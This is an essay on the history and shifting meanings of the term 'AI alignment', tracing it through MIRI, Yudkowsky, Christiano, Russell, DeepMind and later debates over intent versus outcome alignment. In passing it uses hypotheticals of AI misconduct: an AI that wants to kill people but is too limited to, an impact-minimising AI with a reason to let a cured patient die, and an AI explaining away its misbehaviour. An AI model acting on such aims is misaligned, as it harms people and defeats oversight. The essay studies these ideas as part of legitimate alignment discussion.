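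Yudkowsky went through two attempts to limit an agent's effect on the world. The first penalises the agent for every part of the world its action disturbs. This seems to work until the agent learns Newton's law of gravitation, which implies that moving anything affects every particle, so the penalty is the same whatever the agent does. The second penalises the agent for how far the world ends up from where it would have been if the agent had done nothing. An AI that cured someone's cancer would then have a reason to make sure the patient died anyway.

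Examples like these suit "alignment" better than "Friendly", at least in its later sense of an AI that acts on idealised human values. People can agree that the strawberry should go on the plate without working out what humanity would want if it knew more, just as they could agree about the diamond in MIRI's 2014 agenda. In his old wiki entry, Yudkowsky had not counted a "genie" with limited aims as Friendly AI, but on Arbital an AI that carries out limited tasks for its user was a standard topic under alignment.

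The examples still depend on values, though. Flooding and death count against the robot because people care about them, and only someone with values can say that the patient's recovery is a change worth keeping. The word "safely" involves moral judgements, but hardly anybody disputes them. The examples would also have fitted the 2001 definition of Friendly AI, which concerned an AI's actions rather than idealised values.

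Yudkowsky did not formally define "alignment" in his slides or in the abridged transcript. He came closest after the cauldron example. According to MIRI's transcript, he said that when a robot's utility function is "misaligned with our utility function," people who ask how to fix the robot in a way that will not break again later are doing "AI alignment theory."

Christiano later said that a MIRI talk never defined "alignment", but he thought the meaning was clear enough from a slide about how hard it would be "to point AIs in an intuitively intended direction". That slide is not in the Stanford set. It is in Soares's slides for *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI*, which he adapted from a talk by Yudkowsky, so Christiano was probably thinking of a later talk. Soares added that if the builders fail to point the AI in the intended direction, "it doesn't matter which human is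 standing closest to the AI".

### From "beneficial" to "aimable"

In July 2016 MIRI published its second research agenda, *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, which was on machine learning. MIRI had dropped the word "Value" from the start of the planned title. Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues asked how to ensure that learning systems behave in ways "aligned with the interests of the operators". In the 2014 agenda, an aligned system was one that reliably pursued beneficial goals. A system can fit one description but not the other when the operators' interests conflict with everyone else's. An AI that kept its operator in power as a dictator would be aligned with the operator's interests, but few people would call its goals beneficial.

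Taylor and colleagues did not focus strictly on what operators want. They quoted Russell on the values of the human race, and wanted systems to follow their operators' intentions "without posing risks to society at large". In their opening example, the operators' wishes hardly conflict with society's interests. A team asks an AI for a plan to find a cure for Parkinson's disease, and would welcome a plan to rent computers for a broad search but not one that spreads robotic laboratories and damages the biosphere. Most of their eight topics concern how to prevent failures of this kind, for instance by getting a system to ask when its training examples are ambiguous, avoid side effects, or stop when it has done a job well enough.

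They also rejected any solution that depends on the system not knowing a fact it could discover, much as Yudkowsky had rejected false beliefs as a safeguard in 2001. MIRI had referred to an AI's makers or users before, since early drafts of the 2014 agenda mentioned the programmers' intentions. The 2016 wording looks as much like a return to that usage as a departure from the published definition. Soares used similar language in MIRI's *Ensuring smarter-than-human intelligence has a positive outcome*, where he introduced a talk at Google that he had modelled on Yudkowsky's. He described the talk's subject as aligning AI "with operators' goals".

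Bensinger has said that "aligned" came to mean something more like "aimable" at MIRI, meaning that people could reliably direct an AI, whether by getting it to accept correction, limiting its side effects or restricting its abilities. He traced the change to deep learning, the method behind most recent progress in AI. MIRI concluded that AI was advancing too quickly for anyone to settle the details of CEV in time, and that deep learning systems would be much harder to analyse and aim than Yudkowsky had expected in 2001. CEV remained the ultimate goal, but the first advanced AI would do only the minimum needed to stop other AIs from destroying the world.

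According to Bensinger, MIRI then deliberately chose examples with as little philosophy as possible. He gave a harder version of the strawberry task, in which an AI must make two strawberries identical down to their cells without doing anything strange or disruptive.

Texts from 2016 support much of this. At Stanford, Yudkowsky said that MIRI had recently begun to study systems resembling modern machine learning, partly because the method was "suddenly seeming a bit more formidable". *Fundamental Difficulties in Aligning Advanced AI* (Yudkowsky, 2016), his notes for a talk at New York University that October, recommended CEV as a target for "the second AI ever built", and only for builders who were very confident that they could align an AI on something so complicated. Its abstract referred to pointing an AI at values or at "simple tasks".

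There is less evidence that the word itself changed its meaning. Yudkowsky kept the broad definition on Arbital while Taylor and colleagues were writing about operators, and it was still there after his last update in January 2017. Soares also had doubts about Bensinger's account. He said he would not divide the subject the same way, though he said the account might be "better than nothing". He did not say which parts he thought were wrong.

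Wei Dai argued that "Friendliness" had included the problem of understanding people's values better, as in CEV, and that MIRI replaced it with "alignment" as "an apparently exact synonym". Yudkowsky's usage partly supports this. On Arbital, he listed "Friendly AI" as another name for the same research problem. In the abridged transcript of the Stanford talk, he says "friendly AI" twice, though his slides never use the phrase. He gives "How do you build a friendly AI?" as an example of an alignment problem, and later jokes that the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber "solved the friendly AI problem" by proposing that every AI have the single goal of compressing data.

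"Exact" is probably too strong, since people were already using "Friendly AI" in at least two senses by 2012. "Alignment" on Arbital matches the broad sense, an AI that is good for humanity by whatever means. The narrow sense survived there as "totally aligned." Wei Dai quoted an Arbital definition of a totally aligned agent as one that can assess the exact value of any well-described outcome, where "value" means whatever people really do want or really should want. A machine that could only move a strawberry safely would fall far short of that definition, but Yudkowsky could now call the work of building it alignment.

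## How the word spread and its meaning divided

Until 2017 Paul Christiano called his subject "AI control" and wrote about it on a blog at ai-control.com. That year Bensinger objected to "control" in an email thread that included many people from MIRI, and suggested "AI alignment" instead. Christiano agreed and moved the blog to ai-alignment.com. His choice of term was influential because he worked at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and led alignment research there, according to Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026).

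Christiano has described the thread in several comments on LessWrong. As he remembers it, Bensinger wanted the word to refer to what Bostrom had called the second principal-agent problem, in which the people building an AI are the principal and the AI is the agent. Christiano later thought he had misunderstood what Bensinger meant. He saw the main difference as his own definition leaving out "boxing", or sealing an AI off so that it cannot do damage.

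Christiano first met the word in Russell's phrase "value alignment", and before 2017 he used "the alignment problem" for the task of building AI that shares human values. His note about funding research, *AI alignment topics*, which Wei Dai traced to 2017, gave the word a broader meaning, "building AI systems which robustly advance human interests". His 2018 definition, which made him one of the main parties to the later dispute, was narrower than both.

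### A newsletter, a forum and two laboratories

Rohin Shah, a doctoral student at Berkeley, started a weekly research summary called the Alignment Newsletter on 9 April that year (Shah 2018, *Alignment Newsletter*). Dalrymple, whose history of the word credits Russell's essay, wrote that "AI alignment" really took off with the first issue. But Shah later recalled sending that issue only to himself and one test recipient (Shah 2019, *Alignment newsletter one year retrospective*). The growth came later, and after a year he had 889 subscribers.

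The AI Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion, followed in 2018. EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* dates the test version to 10 July and the official launch to 29 October, so Dalrymple's July date refers to the test version. The site replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which shared its name with MIRI's main line of research. Arnold (2018), in *Announcing AlignmentForum.org Beta*, explained that agent foundations was only one approach to alignment and that researchers with different approaches needed to be in touch with each other. The name "alignment" covered all of these approaches. MIRI was still closely connected to the site. When a reader asked why so many posts had appeared on the first day, the reply was that participants in MIRI's summer fellowship had spent the day writing them. Habryka (2018) announced the official launch in *Announcing the new AI Alignment Forum*, a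 guest post on MIRI's website.

In November 2018, DeepMind, the London AI laboratory, published a research plan by Leike, Krueger and colleagues. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* defined the "agent alignment problem" as how to create agents that "behave in accordance with the user's intentions". It proposed splitting the work into two parts. A program called a reward model learns from a user's judgements of the agent's behaviour to predict what the user would approve of, and the agent learns by trial and error to score well with the reward model. This relies on people finding it easier to judge a result than to produce it. For tasks too complex for a person to judge, agents trained earlier would help.

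Jan Leike and his co-authors considered only one agent with one user. They left out two questions they called obviously important but outside their scope: whose preferences an agent should follow, and how to combine the preferences of different people. Yudkowsky's definition on Arbital is about good outcomes in the real world, so anyone who uses it must eventually address these questions. Leike moved to OpenAI in early 2021, and in *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Filan (2023) introduced him as co-leader of its new "superalignment" team.

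The general public met the word a little later. Brian Christian's book *The Alignment Problem*, based on interviews with researchers, came out on 6 October 2020. Wikipedia changed more slowly than Dalrymple's account suggests. In April 2020, an editor proposed on the discussion page *Talk:AI alignment* that a section be renamed from "motivation control" to "alignment", while the article itself was still called "AI control problem". That August, a researcher told the other editors that "AI alignment" was now the preferred term, and one of them suggested building the new article out of the existing article on Friendly AI, which he thought was very out of date. The editors had renamed the "AI control problem" article "AI alignment" by June 2022.

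Counts of the word "alignment" are a poor measure of its spread in AI research. The linguist Mark Liberman, in Language Log's *Alignment* (2025), searched research publications for the word and got about 1.22 million results for 2010 to 2014, 1.20 million for 2015 to 2019 and 967,000 for 2020 to 2024. The total fell by about a fifth while AI researchers were taking up the word. But his search included every use of "alignment", and its uses in fields such as biology and engineering are common enough to hide any growth in the AI sense. David Krueger, who co-wrote the DeepMind plan, gave better evidence in his 2021 doctoral thesis. He wrote that "AI safety" had until recently been the usual term for technical work on AI's threat to human survival, and that "AI alignment" had become more popular.

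### How much of this came from MIRI

Dalrymple concluded that nearly every current use of "AI alignment" descends "at least partially" from MIRI. His main reason was that Russell, the obvious alternative source, never used the word consistently. Russell later spoke of "robustly beneficial" and then "provably beneficial" AI, and finally settled on "control". His 2019 book is subtitled *AI and the Problem of Control*. In *If We Succeed* (2022), Russell still warned of machines pursuing objectives "misaligned with human benefit", but he used the word in passing, not as the name of the problem.

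The word's spread through Christiano supports Dalrymple well. Bensinger, a MIRI employee, persuaded Christiano to change terms, and Christiano took the new one to OpenAI. Leike and his co-authors cited several MIRI papers, including two with "aligning" or "alignment" in the title. But they also cited Russell and Christiano for definitions of the problem, and Christiano had first learned the word from Russell. Shah's newsletter also came from outside MIRI. He developed it during 2018 at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), the Berkeley centre that Russell leads, according to CHAI's *Rohin Shah Professionalizes the Alignment Newsletter* (2019).

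The qualifier "at least partially" makes the claim hard to refute. The claim is probably true of the name but much less true of the meaning. Bensinger himself thinks the narrower sense won because Russell and Christiano argued for it and encouraged others to use it. He has said that MIRI failed to coordinate with Russell and that the result was "a messy patchwork of different definitions".

### An AI that wants to do harm and cannot

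*Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (Christiano, 2018), published on 7 April, two days before the first newsletter, called an AI aligned with its operator, H, if it "is trying to do what H wants it to do". Christiano compared such an AI to a human assistant who is doing their best but may misunderstand an instruction or miss a side effect. An assistant who buys apples because they think their employer likes them is still aligned, even if the employer prefers oranges. Teaching the assistant about the employer's tastes would make them more useful but no more aligned, because the word describes their motives and not their knowledge or skill.

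Christiano called this definition "extremely imprecise". It is not clear exactly what it means for a machine to try to do something. This can't be inferred just from what its makers trained it to do, in the same way that we can't conclude people are trying to have descendants because evolution selected them for it. "What H wants" is even less clear, and he considered working out its meaning part of the problem. He later began to call his sense "intent alignment", including when Filan (2021) asked him in an interview what alignment was. Bensinger calls MIRI's broader sense "outcome alignment".

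The two senses conflict when an AI wants to kill people but its designers have made it too limited to find a way. Suppose it is excellent at chemistry but hopeless at deception, so its best option is to do the chemistry it is asked to do. By Christiano's definition it is misaligned, because it is not trying to do what its operators want. If the limits hold and the chemistry is useful, running it still produces good outcomes, as the Arbital definition requires.

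| Case | Intent alignment | Outcome alignment |
|---|---|---|
| An AI wants to kill people, cannot, and does useful work instead | Misaligned | Aligned, for as long as the limits hold |
| An AI buys apples for someone who prefers oranges | Aligned | Depends on how much harm its mistakes do |
| An AI does its best for an operator who wants to be a dictator | Aligned | Misaligned |

In a 2024 discussion, Bensinger accepted the first case, calling work to make a hostile AI too dumb to succeed "a pretty central example of alignment research", though not a kind he felt optimistic about. He would not necessarily say the same of cutting a computer off from the internet, because that changes the AI's surroundings, not its design. This is narrower than his other statement that MIRI always meant the word to cover confinement. It also departs from MIRI's 2014 definition, which required beneficial goals.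 The murderous chemist clearly fails both that definition and Christiano's.

Someone in the same discussion found it sad to call such a machine aligned, because the word naturally suggests good intentions. Bensinger replied that English already has "well-intentioned" and "benevolent" for that, and that when he hears Russia and China are aligned, he does not assume Russia cares about China as much as about itself. The comparison is fair for ordinary English, but allies of that kind watch each other closely, and a listener who hears that an AI is aligned may conclude that nobody needs to watch it.

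### Which sense came first

Wei Dai thought MIRI's broad sense had priority because it came first. He cited the Arbital page, Christiano's own funding note and a 2017 announcement by Vladimir Slepnev, who counted philosophy and research on "social, economic or political issues" as approaches to alignment. Christiano at first believed the Arbital page was later than his own usage, because the page had no date and the Internet Archive had no copy from before late 2017. He withdrew this claim when he saw that the page was older.

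He did not accept the rest, pointing out that MIRI's 2014 definition was about an AI's goals and was close to his own. Nearly every topic that Arbital listed under alignment also fit the narrow sense. When the question first came up, in April 2018, he and people at MIRI had more or less agreed on a wording that covered both making an AI try to do the right thing and coping with one that does not. They decided not to worry much about the difference because the research problems were nearly the same.

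Wei Dai is right that Arbital's broad definition of alignment is older than Christiano's, but it was not the first. Russell's essay and MIRI's agenda both came earlier, and both tied alignment to a machine's objectives. If the earliest use settled the meaning, "alignment" would have a sense close to Russell's, which neither Dai nor Christiano was defending.

Christiano's stronger objection was that the broad definition excludes almost nothing. An AI that predicts the world more accurately will probably produce better outcomes, so work on making AI more capable would count as alignment. So would work on AI ethics, or on sharing AI's economic benefits, if the person using the word thinks these matter for the future. Most researchers believe their work will do some good, so each of them could call it alignment. He called the definition "extremely bad", and said that people who adopt it cannot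 complain when others use "alignment" for anything.

Wei Dai was more concerned about problems that the narrow definition leaves out. An AI that sincerely tries to help might give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral judgement cannot keep up. It might also produce arguments that are wrong but extremely persuasive. He worried that if "alignment" excluded such problems, people would think them less important, and that he would seem to agree whenever he used the word as Christiano did. Christiano conceded part of this. He regretted having written in his 2018 post that the excluded problems were much less urgent, and thought it was bad to use a definition to settle priorities.

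He still thought them less urgent. He put the chance that AI would become solidly superhuman within about 20 years at more than a third, and guessed that failures of alignment would then destroy perhaps 20% of the future's value. Taking the chance as a third, the expected loss is a little under 7%, or about 0.3% for each of the 20 years. He guessed that work on how society's values change would be perhaps ten times less cost-effective than work on alignment. He made clear that these were guesses, but they show that he had an argument for his priorities that did not depend on the definition.

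### After GPT-3

The argument had so far been among a few dozen people who mostly shared the same fears, but language models drew in many more people. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could translate a word into French if the user typed a list of fruits with their French names and left the last name blank, but it did not follow instructions. Krueger explains in *Alignment vs. Safety, part 2* that GPT-3 already had the ability to do such tasks, and that alignment techniques turned it into a product by training it to act as if it wanted to do what people asked. Problems that most AI researchers had dismissed suddenly became central to their work. Many of them began to use "alignment" to mean getting a model to do what they wanted, whether it had failed because it was unwilling or because it lacked the knowledge.

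Some earlier users of the word "alignment" felt that the companies had taken it from them. One complained that OpenAI had presented InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, as alignment work, though it seemed to do nothing to reduce the risk of extinction. Another wrote in about 2023 that the goal of alignment was to keep AI from killing everyone. Christiano answered that the word had never meant that, and that Russell, MIRI and he himself had all used it for something broader than survival. He thought the community had defined its terms badly and smuggled claims about the world into its definitions, and he did not think outsiders had corrupted a clear term.

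The other writer conceded that the word had never referred only to extinction, but still maintained that teaching GPT to understand and follow instructions is a matter of capability. Christiano distinguished teaching a model to understand an instruction, which improves its capability, from training a model that already understands the instruction to follow it, which is alignment. This distinction is clear in principle but harder to apply to a system like InstructGPT, because a user who gets a bad answer usually cannot tell whether the model failed to understand the instruction or understood it and did not follow it.

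A later essay, *What just happened?*, goes further and argues that the distinction between alignment research and capabilities research is now mostly meaningless, because alignment researchers did so much to advance AI over the past decade. Christiano helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, the method of training models on people's judgements that made them commercially useful. He had warned that the broad definition of alignment would include work on capabilities, but work that fitted his narrow definition also made AI more capable.

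Yudkowsky also complained that the meaning of "alignment" had drifted, but Christiano had little sympathy for this complaint. Yudkowsky's own use had changed too. On Arbital, he had required good outcomes. In a later passage on why alignment is hard, he wrote that "if there are any survivors, you solved alignment", and that he no longer cared how anyone did it. This still defines alignment by outcomes and ignores the AI's motives, but it lowers the standard from a good future to one with any survivors. He thought existing methods were not on course to meet even that standard.

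"AI notkilleveryoneism" was an attempt to find a name whose meaning nobody could dilute. One critic of the movement wrote that Yudkowsky had led a campaign to replace both "AI safety" and "AI alignment" with it, but that it had not caught on and the movement now had no name its members endorsed. Christiano called the proposal amusing and was sympathetic to it as a name for preventing AI from deliberately killing everyone. In March, MIRI (2023) published a post about a kind of "AI notkilleveryoneism (alignment) problem", with the old word in brackets. The new term's meaning is clear, but it would be at least as awkward in a grant application as "Friendly AI", which Muehlhauser had found whimsical in 2014.

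Another LessWrong member proposed replacing "alignment" with two terms. "Aimability" would mean getting an AI to do what its maker or user intends, for good or ill, and "goalcraft" would mean choosing goals that lead to the best outcomes. In his Twitter polls, people were about evenly split over which of these "alignment" meant. He compared using one word for both to having a single discipline for people who build car engines and people who decide where to drive. He also worried that without a separate word for the choice of goals, hardly anyone would work on it, because researchers can measure progress on aimability and publish it. Yudkowsky's comparison with a rocket separates the same two questions. The proposal assumes that each can be answered without the other, which is doubtful when an AI has to guess what its user would want in a situation the user never considered.

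### The word in 2025 and 2026

Laboratories and conferences still kept the word "alignment". In 2025 the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, whose symposium had included the 2002 paper on "user-agent value alignment", invited papers for a special track on AI alignment at its next conference. Liberman quotes the invitation, whose topics included government policy, malicious users and ways for the public to help choose an AI's values. That list would cover nearly all research on the effects of AI, as Christiano had predicted of the broad definition.

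The invitation made Liberman curious about the word's history. In Language Log's *Interpersonal and socio-cultural alignment* (2025), he agreed with a reader who traced the AI sense to Yudkowsky or his circle, and he cited the Stanford talk of 2016, though Russell's essay and MIRI's agenda are both earlier. He also found what he considered an almost exact parallel in a 1976 paper by the sociologists Randall Stokes and John Hewitt. They used "alignment" for the fit between what people do and what their culture expects, and "aligning actions" for the apologies, excuses and disclaimers people use to repair it. Liberman found no sign that Yudkowsky had read them. The parallel is looser than he suggests, because a good excuse can restore alignment in the sociologists' sense, whereas alignment researchers would worry more about an AI that explained away its misbehavior than about one that only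 misbehaved.

When Christiano joined the board of OpenAI's foundation in September 2026, Axios called him an "AI safety official" in its headline. OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, credited him with helping to "define the field of AI alignment", and Christiano said that alignment "remains a difficult technical problem". Neither man said which sense of "alignment" he meant. Krueger thinks this vagueness makes AI seem safer than it is. He writes that when companies call a model aligned, they mean that it seems aligned to them, and they have no convincing proof. They also usually mean that it is a tool that follows instructions, but a model can follow instructions well without having values that would make it safe to put in charge of anything.

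The labels that were supposed to end the confusion have also begun to shift in meaning. Krueger explains "intent alignment" as the AI behaving as intended, whereas Christiano coined the term for what the AI is trying to do. The murderous chemist behaves as intended, and so meets Krueger's definition. Krueger has also noticed that "safety" and "alignment" have swapped social standing. A researcher recently told him, "I just do alignment, not that crazy safety stuff", and he thinks the same person might have said the reverse five years earlier.

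People also use the word for things other than machines. In his Language Log post on the conference track, Liberman recalled serving on an advisory committee for "Aligning Research to Impact Autism", one of four initiatives of the "Coalition for Aligning Science". A reader who works in technology once took a concern to a manager, who answered, "I am totally aligned with you."
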